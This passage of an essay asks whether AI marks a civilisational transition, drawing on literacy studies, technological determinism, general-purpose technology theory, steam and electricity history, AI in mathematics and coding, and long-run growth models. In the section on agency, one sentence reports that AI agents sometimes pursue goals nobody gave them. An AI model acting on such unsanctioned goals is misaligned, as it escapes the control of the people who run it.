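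Another test was based on how hard the script is to read. It has no spaces between words and does not mark tone, so readers try out strings of syllables aloud until they make sense. When Scribner and Cole played recordings of sentences broken into syllables, advanced readers understood them best, but they had no advantage when the sentences were broken into whole words.

Literacy did have effects, then, but they were closely tied to what people used it for. This is strong evidence against the idea that learning to read is enough to make someone think abstractly, but weaker evidence against Goody and Watt, who wrote mainly about whole societies over many generations. The Vai used their script for only a few purposes, such as letters and funeral lists, so their case could not show what libraries, written laws and a long tradition of criticism might do. Writing could also have changed thought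 indirectly, by making schools possible. But in that case it did so only together with particular institutions, and a historian cannot date the change from the first appearance of a script.

### Strong and weak determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology drives social change. In the strong form that Chandler (1995) describes, technology is the sole or main cause of changes in society. Karl Marx came close to it when he wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) examined this view and accepted a weaker version of it.

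He first argued that technologies of production appear in a roughly fixed order. Different inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and people cannot build what they lack the knowledge or skill to make. Hero of Alexandria had a steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy. A useful engine needed large, accurately made iron cylinders, and even James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit.

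Heilbroner then argued that machines shape the organisation of work. A craftsman could work at home and choose his hours, whereas a steam-powered factory needed workers in one place at fixed times, with managers to supervise them. But this leaves open who owns the factory. The Soviet Union had much the same machines as the capitalist countries but no capitalists, so Heilbroner thought Marx should have written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager rather than the industrial capitalist.

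He also warned against overstating the effect of machines on society. Japan had women office workers who hardly used typewriters, which counted against some engineers' belief that the typewriter had brought women into office work. He argued for a "soft determinism", in which society and technology shape each other. He thought technology had been a major force mainly in the West since 1700, when markets and later science began to produce a steady stream of inventions. If he was right, a rule based on industrial Britain may not apply to the beginnings of farming.

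Marx's own example illustrates how society can also shape technology, since feudal lords influenced which mill people used. The sociologist MacKenzie cites the historian Marc Bloch's finding that lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they could collect dues more easily at a central water mill.

A society can also reject a technology that is readily available. *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian* (White, 1974) describes how Jewish, Armenian and Greek subjects of Muslim rulers ran printing presses long before anyone there printed in Turkish, Persian or Arabic. The same rulers readily adopted European guns. White suspected that their elites feared the effects of cheap books, but he knew of no study of their reasons.

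Lewis Mumford argued in *Technics and Civilization* (1934) that human choices came before the machines. He traced modern technology back to the Middle Ages and considered the clock, rather than the steam engine, the key machine of the industrial age. Monasteries had kept regular hours of prayer before they had mechanical clocks, and clocks later helped turn time into something people could buy and sell. In his view, moral, economic and political choices had produced an industrial economy that served most people badly, and people could choose differently.

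Mumford was probably right that a demand for order and profit came before many of the machines, but something that comes later can still be a cause. A factory owner in 1750 could want long hours and high output as much as one in 1850, but without powered machinery he could not have reached anything like the same scale. There is therefore a good case that steam was a cause, though people also needed the right institutions and other inventions, and only a poor case for the stirrup.

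### What only hindsight can settle

White could argue about Martel's motives because he knew what happened in the following centuries. Arthur Danto, who invented the Ideal Chronicler, used the term "narrative sentence" for one that describes an event by referring to a later one, such as "The author of the laws of motion was born in 1642". Isaac Newton's neighbours could have recorded his birth, but they could not have described it that way. Historians depend on such sentences. Van den Akker notes in *Knowledge and Narrative* that they let us judge actions by consequences that the people involved neither intended nor could have known.

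"AI began a civilisational transition in the 2020s" is also a narrative sentence, because it refers to changes that have to last. More research can supply a missing concept, but *What did Danto show?* points out that no amount of information about the present is enough when the later events have not happened yet. On Danto's view of time, the sentence about AI is neither true nor false yet.

Researchers can reach only a provisional verdict in 2026 on whether AI is causing a transition, because the answer depends partly on whether the changes last. They can already study whether a change depends on AI, for example by comparing similar firms that adopted it at different times. They can only forecast whether the change will last, but some forecasts are better supported than others.

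White's lecture gives some idea of how far such forecasts can reach. The spinning wheel came to Europe in the thirteenth century. A shrewd merchant could have predicted cheaper linen, and perhaps cheaper paper, since paper-makers used linen rags. White doubted that anyone could have predicted the next step. As paper replaced parchment, the scribe's wages became the largest cost of a book, which gave people a reason to look for a mechanical way of writing, and so led to Gutenberg. (White had learned some caution by then. He admitted that he had no proof that paper went on getting cheaper.)

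A technology's early performance can also be a poor guide to its later importance. When cannon appeared in Florence in 1326, they were expensive, inaccurate and slower than the trebuchet, a stone-throwing machine with a heavy counterweight. White thought any sensible adviser would have recommended the trebuchet for at least another hundred years, but armies had largely abandoned it by 1400, perhaps because cannon were loud and impressive. Small effects so far are therefore weak evidence that AI will not matter much. Large effects may not last, so anyone who judges AI now should say what later evidence would change their verdict.

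### Agent or cultural technology

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that comparisons with earlier inventions understate AI because it is an agent. A printing press cannot decide which books to print, but an AI system can make decisions and produce ideas of its own, including, he suggests, religious ones. If he is right, Sawyer's objection to White is weaker for AI, because an AI agent makes some of the decisions about its use that riders had to make for the stirrup.

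In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reject this picture, arguing that large models are a way for people to use information other people have produced, much like print or a library catalogue. The models also reorganise that information, as a market does when it reduces countless facts about supply and demand to a price. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. A real agent would perceive a changing world, act on it, revise its beliefs and form new goals. They thought that large models did none of this and that making them bigger would not help.

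Part of this was already out of date by the end of 2026. AI agents look at the results of the programs they run and change their plans when something fails, so they do act on a changing world, though one made mostly of software. The article also predicted that models would do worst in situations rare or absent in their training data. That is hard to reconcile with their proofs of long-open conjectures, because the human writing from which they learned mathematics did not contain those proofs.

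Goals are a harder case because an agent sets itself many smaller goals while doing a task, but a person or a company usually chooses the task. Agents sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, because developers cannot yet fully control what agents learn. Even so, people decide whether to run them, what to connect them to and how much to let them do without approval. Harari is right that AI makes decisions that earlier tools left to people, but it makes most of them inside organisations that people set up and could still change.

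Farrell and colleagues are right that a technology does not need to be an agent to have enormous effects. They argue that seeing AI as a cultural technology makes its potential impact look larger, since print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. So the dispute over whether AI is an agent does not settle whether it marks a transition, and matters more for where to look for the causes. If AI works like print, most of its effects will depend on what people do with it, as the effects of the Vai script did. The more it works as an agent, the more of its effects will come from choices that no person made, and the harder it will be for a society to refuse those effects while keeping the technology.

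## Spread through the economy: general-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam, electricity and computers are the standard examples. Whether AI meets this criterion does not depend on whether it is an agent. Researchers can measure much of what the criterion requires while a technology is still young, so they may be able to tell whether AI qualifies before anyone knows whether its effects will last.

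### Three traits and a feedback loop

The usual definition comes from a 1995 article by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, "General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?". They gave three traits:

- Pervasiveness: most sectors of the economy come to use the technology.
- Improvement: it gets better over time, which lowers costs for its users.
- Innovation spawning: it makes it easier for those users to invent new products and processes.

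Innovation spawning creates a feedback loop. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, a better core technology raises the payoff from inventing things that use it, and each of those inventions raises the payoff from improving the core. For example, when chipmakers fit more transistors on a chip, computing gets cheaper, and it becomes worth putting electronics into toys and phones. The firms that make those products then buy more chips, which gives chipmakers a reason to improve them again.

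The loop can also stall. A chipmaker captures only part of what its customers gain from a better chip. A phone maker that enlarges the market for chips helps every other chip user, but none of them pays the phone maker for that benefit. Each side also has to guess what the other will do. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that firms acting separately would tend to invest too little and too late in such a technology.

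### A list that starts with farming

In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar applied a similar idea to the whole period since farming began. They defined a general-purpose technology as a single technology that people can recognise as the same thing throughout its life. It starts with much room for improvement and comes to be widely used for many purposes, with many spillovers, which are effects on people other than those who make or buy it. The light bulb is widely used but does not qualify, because it has only one use.

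Their list of examples is long. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give an adapted version with sixteen entries:

| First large effect | Technologies |
|---|---|
| 9000–8000 BCE | domesticated plants |
| 3400–3200 BCE | writing |
| 1200 BCE | iron |
| Early Middle Ages | waterwheel |
| 15th century | three-masted sailing ship, printing |
| 18th century | factory system, steam engine |
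| 19th century | railway, internal combustion engine |
| Early 20th century | electricity, motor vehicle, mass production |
| Late 20th century | lean production, computer, internet |

The factory system and lean production (a way of running a factory with little stock or waste) are forms of organisation rather than devices. Lipsey and his co-authors also counted new organisations among the effects of general-purpose technologies. The three-masted ship, for example, led to the joint-stock company, which merchants used to fund long trading voyages.

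The list includes printing, even though economists have found no evidence that it raised productivity across whole economies. A technology can therefore be listed without a measured rise in output, based on a judgement about how widely people used it and what they used it for.

### Why steam took so long

Economists measure such a rise with growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among its sources. It starts from a simple equation for what an economy produces:

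$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is how efficiently the economy uses both. The exponent α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. If g stands for a yearly growth rate, output per worker grows like this:

$$g_{Y/L} = \alpha \, g_{K/L} + g_A$$

Workers produce more either because they have more equipment or because the economy gets more out of the same equipment and labour. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, separated steam engines from everything else in this equation for Britain. The contribution of steam then has two parts:

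$$\text{contribution of steam} = s \, g_{H/L} + \gamma \, g_{A_S}$$

The first part is the contribution of extra equipment, calculated by multiplying s, the share of national income earned by steam engines, by the growth of steam horsepower per worker. The second part is the gain from steam power becoming cheaper to supply, weighted by γ, the size of steam power relative to the economy.

Stationary steam engines, the kind that drove mills and pumps, are an example of this from 1870 to 1910. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and income from the engines made up 2.2% of national income, so the extra equipment added 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year, to growth. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Britain was using 9.659 million horsepower by the end of the period, so the saving was £37.67 million, or 1.84% of national output.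 Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 points a year, which brings the total contribution to 0.14 points a year.

Crafts did the same for railways, which depended on steam, and for earlier periods. The table gives his estimates of how much steam added to the growth of output per worker, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
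| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

James Watt patented his engine in 1769, so by this reckoning its largest effect came about 80 years later. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt.

The main reason for the delay was cost. A Lancashire textile mill paid about as much for a horsepower in 1830 as in 1800, and waterwheels were still good value for many jobs. Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, when engines made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital. High-pressure engines burned much less coal, but textile mills could not use them profitably until manufacturers had a better boiler in the early 1840s. The best engines of the early twentieth century needed a fifteenth as much coal for the same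 power as those in use before Watt. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and most farms had none.

Crafts's estimates leave out spillovers, such as the advantages of bringing factories together in large towns. He thinks these were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had developed the main advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. The spillovers may have been large after that, and counting them would make steam's effect appear even later. The method also cannot show how much slower Britain would have grown without steam, because investors would have put their money into something else.

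In 1830, sixty years after Watt's patent, an economist using these methods would have found almost no effect from steam. An economist measuring AI today could be misled in the same way. But steam's contribution never became large. At its peak rate, it would have raised output per worker by about 8% over twenty years. Crafts thinks it is a mistake to attribute nineteenth-century British growth mainly to steam.

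In his comparison, computing and telecoms equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990 and 1.79 points between 1996 and 2001, almost five times steam's highest yearly contribution. Differences in how statisticians measure prices exaggerate the gap, though probably not by much. Judging transitions by yearly contribution to growth would therefore rank the arrival of computers above the age of steam, a ranking hardly anyone accepts.

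### Light bulb, dynamo and microscope

How long a technology raises growth may matter more than how much it raises growth in a given year. Baily and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the US Federal Reserve, use three older inventions to explain the difference.

The light bulb made work safer and easier to see. Productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing bulbs. Once they all had them, growth returned to its earlier rate, though output per hour stayed higher.

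The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, is their example of a general-purpose technology. Steam-powered factories used belts and shafts to carry power from a central engine to each machine. Replacing the belts and shafts with wires and electric motors saved energy, a first gain much like the light bulb's. But wires could go anywhere, so factory owners could also rearrange their machines to suit the work. Each further invention of this kind brought another temporary boost, and because the boosts overlapped, growth stayed high for longer. According to Crafts, the largest gains in the United States came about forty years after the first commercial power stations.

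The microscope is an invention in the method of invention, meaning one that makes research itself more productive. If new ideas become easier to find, growth can stay higher for a long time, because new ideas raise productivity.

Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code, is both a dynamo and a microscope. They use the three traits to organise their evidence that it is a general-purpose technology. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), an updated version of the argument, collects surveys of adoption whose results differ widely. The US Census Bureau found about 17% of American firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88% a few months earlier. Most of the gap is probably due to McKinsey surveying many large companies, while the Census Bureau surveys firms of all sizes,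 most of which are small. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it every day.

They cite two kinds of knock-on invention: the chat window that made these systems easy to use, and agents that fix computer code or handle hospital paperwork. They judge improvement by cost rather than test scores, since a model that scores higher only because its developer spent more on it does not raise productivity. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months until 2024, and the price of a given amount of computing on a graphics chip fell by about 24% a year between 2007 and 2024.

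This is good evidence for pervasiveness and improvement. The evidence for innovation spawning is weaker, because most of the resulting inventions are ways of delivering AI to users. They are more like better sockets and switches than factories rearranged around electric power. Baily and colleagues say it is an open question whether firms will reorganise. They also warn that the gains may take decades, as those from computers did, and that generative AI must offset the fading effect of earlier information technology before growth can rise.

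Their case for the microscope relies on several signs that researchers use AI. Programmers and scientists make up a much larger share of the people who use Anthropic's model Claude than of the workforce. From 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research when speaking to investors. Patents on AI also rose, but this is weak evidence that AI helps people invent, because the patents are for AI itself. None of these measures shows that research became more productive, and most would look the same whether scientists used AI for research or to write grant applications.

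An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (2025), reviewed the theory and early evidence and came to a similar view. It finds that generative AI appears to have all three traits and expects the largest gains to come from innovation spawning. It adds that these gains may take time and will depend on government policy.

### A test of the microscope: mathematics

Baily and colleagues saw a possible limit on AI as a research tool. Some researchers think AI models don't grasp underlying structure and rely on "a bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. If so, AI could help with routine work but would seldom discover anything fundamental.

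In mathematics, that worry is now largely out of date. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the leading AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and says that within a few months AI, or people relying heavily on it, had solved dozens of them. These include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which an Anthropic mathematician proved with Claude in November 2026.

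On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published solutions or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that the computing for each result cost between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it failed on about nine in ten. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total cost per result was up to about $11,000, still far less than a mathematician's annual salary. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which refute a general claim with a single case. Most of the others proved or disproved something general, which a search for odd cases does not easily explain.

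AI has made open questions in mathematics far easier to settle, but mathematicians may not understand its proofs. A microscope, by contrast, helped biologists because they could see what it showed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of code for a program that checks proofs. The checkers confirmed that every step is valid, but mathematicians expected to spend months understanding why the proof works.

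Many mathematicians had already objected to the way companies were doing this. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accepted that AI could solve major problems in many fields. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), they complained that companies using open problems to test new models might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues had signed the declaration by October.

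When he wrote *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he thinks people who harp on this misunderstand how mathematics becomes useful. He has no doubt that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in the papers, they would find new uses for them, some of them practical. He adds that people could also leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI. His view seems right, and it means the effect on the economy has hardly begun. AI is already an invention in the method of invention for mathematics because it lowers research costs, but the higher productivity that economists expect from such inventions will take longer.

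Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case for AI, because a computer can check a proof quickly and cheaply and the work needs no laboratory. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and a new drug needs trials on patients, however quickly someone thought of it. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems does not transfer far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

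### More code, fewer extra products

Programming is a better guide to the rest of the economy because a program has to go through an organisation before anyone can use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where, in June 2025, the chief technology officer ordered a doubling of output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting.

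The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. A simple comparison with other developers would have been misleading, because keen early adopters had been unusually productive even before they used AI.

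Developers made about 12% more pull requests when they first used the tools, and the gain kept growing with practice. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain, so longer hours do not explain most of it. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The gains were concentrated in newer code and barely appeared in the oldest.

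Each reviewer, however, now had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, although some faults take years to show. He and colleagues regard the company as close to an upper bound, because it paid for unlimited use of AI and had encouraged its staff to experiment. Each developer also chose when to adopt AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

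AI can help with reviewing too, but the results of *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) do not support the idea that this removes the extra load that AI-written code creates. Only 1% of the developers surveyed had no experience of using AI for review, and interviews suggested that developers often turned to it because they already had too much to read.

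Pull requests are still several steps away from software that customers use. In research reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Such a gap can arise when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose writing code is a third of the work behind a release, and AI makes that third 2.8 times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. The total work falls to 0.67 + 0.33/2.8, or about 79% of what it was, so the same team can release about 27% more. Even if writing code took no time, the team could release only 50% more. To exceed that, it would have to speed up testing, reviewing and deciding what to build.

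Factory owners faced much the same problem when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and left the belts and machines where they were. They took decades to learn how to rearrange their factories. Software companies may adapt faster because they have no heavy machinery to move and their AI tools are improving quickly. But studies so far mostly show AI speeding up one step in an older way of working. AI's effect on overall economic growth depends on how many of the other steps it can take over.

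### Perez: plastics in the age of mass production

The economist Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, argues that asking about one technology at a time is a mistake. She distinguishes a revolutionary technology, which transforms many industries, from a technological revolution, which is a "strongly interrelated constellation" of many inventions. A constellation usually includes a cheap input that every industry can use, such as oil, along with new products and new infrastructure. Perez counts five since the eighteenth century:

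| Began | Technological revolution |
|---|---|
| 1770s | the industrial revolution |
| 1830s | steam and railways |
| 1870s | steel, electricity and heavy engineering |
| 1910s | oil, cars and mass production |
| 1970s | computing and telecommunications |

Perez argues that AI belongs to the computing revolution, because it depends on the internet, which depends on powerful microprocessors. She compares it to plastics, which arrived in the 1930s, midway through the age of mass production. Plastics and other synthetic materials spread into every industry from textiles to construction, made many skills obsolete and ruined the economies of several countries that exported natural materials, but they did not start a new age. She says much the same of electricity, which needed cheap steel for its equipment and cables.

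She thinks the distinction matters for policy. The early decades of a revolution are turbulent, and governments tend to intervene little while investors pay for experiments. Later, governments have to create institutions that spread the benefits, as the welfare state did for mass production. If AI is a late stage of the computing revolution, those institutions are overdue.

Perez is right that no invention transforms an economy alone, and the figures for steam support her. AI does depend on computers, as she says, but that doesn't determine which revolution AI belongs to. She counts both microprocessors and railways as helping to start new revolutions, although microprocessors depend on electricity and railways depended on the steam engine and iron. She also accepts that a forerunner can appear during one revolution and become central to the next, as cheap steel did after appearing late in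 the age of railways. She suggests that AI might similarly combine with biotechnology and new materials in a sixth revolution.

The comparison with plastics also looks weaker than it did in 2024. Plastics changed what factories made but did not help chemists invent new plastics. AI now solves research problems and helps develop its successors, so it may speed up invention in fields that have little to do with computing. If it does, the feedback loop would work through research as well as sales, and AI would resemble a forerunner more than a late addition to the computing age.

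Even if AI begins a sixth revolution in Perez's sense, which would put it alongside the motor car, that would not amount to a civilisational transition. She counts five such revolutions in about 250 years, and historians usually treat all of them as parts of one change from farming to industry.

### Electricity passes too

The economists' criterion has the same problem. It includes farming and steam, and it excludes the telephone, which spread almost everywhere but had few uses. But it also includes the waterwheel, the three-masted ship and lean production. Ten of the sixteen technologies on the list date from after 1700. If each of those had marked a transition, Britain would have gone through one about every thirty years.

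Electricity is the clearest example of a general-purpose technology. It lit the streets, let cities spread along tram lines and eventually reached every part of the economy. Yet few people rank it with farming as a marker of a civilisational transition. Countries that adopted it already had factories, wage labour and large cities, and they kept all of these. Electricity was probably one part of the larger transition to industry. But in that case, meeting the criterion shows only that a technology may belong to a transition, and other evidence is needed to show that there is one.

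The criterion gives an early answer, but that answer can be a guess. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's original list included nanotechnology, which they expected to have its effect sometime in the twenty-first century. The case for AI is stronger, because people already use it across much of the economy and it is still getting better and cheaper. It qualifies as a general-purpose technology if firms reorganise around it as they did around electric motors, and the results in mathematics suggest that it may also become an important invention in the method of invention. That would justify Sundar Pichai's comparison of AI with electricity. Assessing his claim that it is more profound than electricity requires a criterion that distinguishes electricity from farming.

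## A change in the rate of economic growth

Farming and industry seem to have changed the growth rate of the whole world economy, which most general-purpose technologies have not done. This suggests a stricter criterion, that a technology marks a transition if it starts a new growth mode, a long period in which world output doubles at a roughly steady rate. The economist Robin Hanson explained the idea for general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). In his view, fire, writing, computers and plastics did not start new growth modes. He thinks almost every invention, however useful, happens within a growth mode and changes the growth rate little.

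### Hunting, farming and industry

The test comes from a more technical paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, last revised December 2000), in which Hanson tried to describe two million years of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. Nobody recorded world product for most of that time, so the economic historian Bradford DeLong had worked it out from estimates of population, since most people lived near subsistence and output rose roughly in step with their numbers. Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures with two newer population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE, which gave him 54 data points.

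His first model adds up several economies, each growing at its own constant rate:

$$Y(t) = \sum_i c_i \, 2^{t/\tau_i}$$

Here Y is world product, τ is the doubling time of a mode and c is its size at the starting date. All the modes exist from the beginning, but a fast one starts so small that nobody would notice it until it overtook the slower ones.

The model needed four terms to fit well. Three of them looked like hunting, farming and industry. The other, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning, and Hanson suspected it was there only because a plain sum switches too abruptly from farming to industry. He therefore preferred a version in which each switch can be sharp or gradual. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y like this:

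$$C(x, y) = (x^p + y^p)^{1/p}$$

When p is 1, this is the plain sum. When p is large, output follows whichever mode is bigger, so the switch is sudden, and when p is close to zero, the switch is very slow. The best fit had a p of 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry. Hanson attributes the low value for industry to industry and farming helping each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial techniques improved farming.

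| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest from | Doubling time, preferred version | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| (unnamed) | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions include the transitions to farming and industry, but they treat electricity differently. Taken literally, the plain sum has a separate transition in 1903, just as electric power was spreading. In the preferred version, electricity belongs to the same long change as steam. The average error was 1.8% for the plain sum and 1.7% for the preferred version, so the data hardly favour either. Hanson preferred three modes mainly because he could say what each one was.

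### From nine days to four years

Hanson then asked what would happen if the next change resembled the earlier ones. In his preferred version, farming grew 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. Industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, or 329 weeks. Dividing that by 246 or 144 gives a new mode in which the world economy doubles every 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. The plain sum gives anything from 18 days to four years, because some of its increases in growth rate were much smaller. The two versions fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts can differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

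The forecast also changed from one version to the next. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message announcing the first draft in June 1998, put the next doubling time between a month and four years. By May 2000 he was giving it in weeks, and his abstract that December says "days, not years". That last change is mostly one of wording, since two weeks is fourteen days. His 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum gives a range from a week to a month. He calculates this by speeding up an economy that doubles every 15 years by a factor of 60 to 250, but those numbers give three weeks to three months. Starting from the fitted 6.3 years would give roughly the range he printed.

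The timing is even less certain. Hanson calculated that the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996 if industry had multiplied output only as much as hunting or farming did. He also treated the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier mode, and using that mode for the comparison gives 2072. To check the method, he fitted both models to the data up to 1900 and used them to predict growth in the twentieth century. The plain sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred version predicted only 22-fold.

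Two transitions are a tiny sample, and a third might not resemble them. Hanson acknowledged this in his December abstract, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster growth mode within a century. His paper is more useful for defining what a transition would look like in the growth figures than for forecasting one.

### One accelerating process

The main rival to Hanson's model has no modes at all. It describes growth since prehistory with a single equation:

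$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{1+b}$$

If b is zero, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. If b is above zero, a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people.

The time the economy takes to grow from Y to 2Y follows from the equation:

$$T = \int_Y^{2Y} \frac{dy}{a\,y^{1+b}} = \frac{1-2^{-b}}{ab}\,Y^{-b}$$

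The next doubling starts from 2Y instead of Y, which multiplies the result by 2^(−b). If b is 1, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Adding up all the doublings that ever follow gives

$$T + 2^{-b}T + 2^{-2b}T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-2^{-b}}$$

which is a finite number of years. The economy would double infinitely many times before a fixed date, so its output on that date would be infinite. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this kind of curve to world population and got a date of Friday 13 November 2026. The day has now passed, with world population still finite and growing more slowly than when they wrote.

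*Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, using DeLong's series. The right-hand column below shows what would happen if each doubling took 0.55 times as long as the one before (a b of a little under 0.9). That ratio makes the two columns agree in 1000 and 1975, so the meaningful comparison is in the rows between them.

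| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Years at a constant ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 | 550 |
| 1765 | 200 | 300 |
| 1860 | 100 | 165 |
| 1900 | 40 | 90 |
| 1940 | 40 | 50 |
| 1960 | 20 | 27 |
| 1975 | 15 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 | 8 |

The equation fits the general pattern of growth up to 1975, although growth sped up more in the nineteenth century than it predicts. It fails badly after 1975, when it predicts that output would have become infinite in about 1993.

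If growth was one accelerating process, there are no separate transitions for a technology to mark. The growth rate depends only on the size of the economy. Farming and steam were among the ideas that made the economy bigger, but neither changed a or b, and every stretch of the curve has the same shape once rescaled. A historian could still draw a line where growth passed 1% a year, but 1% would be as arbitrary as Morgan's choice of pottery. Christiano points out that if we measure time in doublings instead of years, about half of history falls within the periods of rapid acceleration around the two "revolutions", so rapid acceleration was not unusual. On this view, an AI boom would be a return to the old curve, even if it changed people's lives enormously.

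### What the ancient figures can support

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) turned this equation into a statistical model. He added random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries, and let each shock affect all later growth. Using estimates of world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019, he found a b of 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. Most of the actual figures fell near the middle of the range the model predicted. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047.

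Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It might collapse, or it might speed up enormously, most plausibly because of AI, although he does not expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. In one of his simulations, which included a natural resource that production depletes, output shot upwards and then fell to zero.

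He also tested whether errors in the ancient data could have misled him. Raising or lowering all the ancient figures, with larger changes for older ones, moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050. But the test shifts all the figures in the same direction, so it does not help much if the pattern within them is guesswork.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that it is. He traced the population estimates in the economist Michael Kremer's classic 1993 paper on accelerating growth, and found that those for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. DeLong and Roodman relied on the same estimates, so the problem affects Hanson's modes as well as the accelerating curve. Other sources would not help much, since What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*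 (2023) compares six datasets of ancient population and describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work".

The figures for hunters are even worse. Hanson's case for a hunting mode of steady growth depends heavily on his estimate that half a million people were alive around 750,000 BCE. Roodman checked the source and found that its assumptions about territory and density imply nearly ten million. Only about four million people were alive when farming began, so with the higher figure there would have been no steady growth among hunters.

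Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that a single jump explains this at least as well as a long acceleration. In a reply in the comments, Christiano accepts that the ancient figures are too poor to show whether growth sped up between 10,000 BCE and 1500. But he argues that three separate exponentials ought to fit better than one curve because they have more adjustable parameters, and that they nevertheless fit badly after 1500, when the data are good and show growth speeding up over several doublings. He suspects that people believe in separate revolutions largely because they have always heard history told that way.

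His point about the period after 1500 is a good argument against a sudden jump, but a weaker one against Hanson's preferred version, in which the change to industry is extremely gradual. The data are probably insufficient to settle whether history had separate growth modes.

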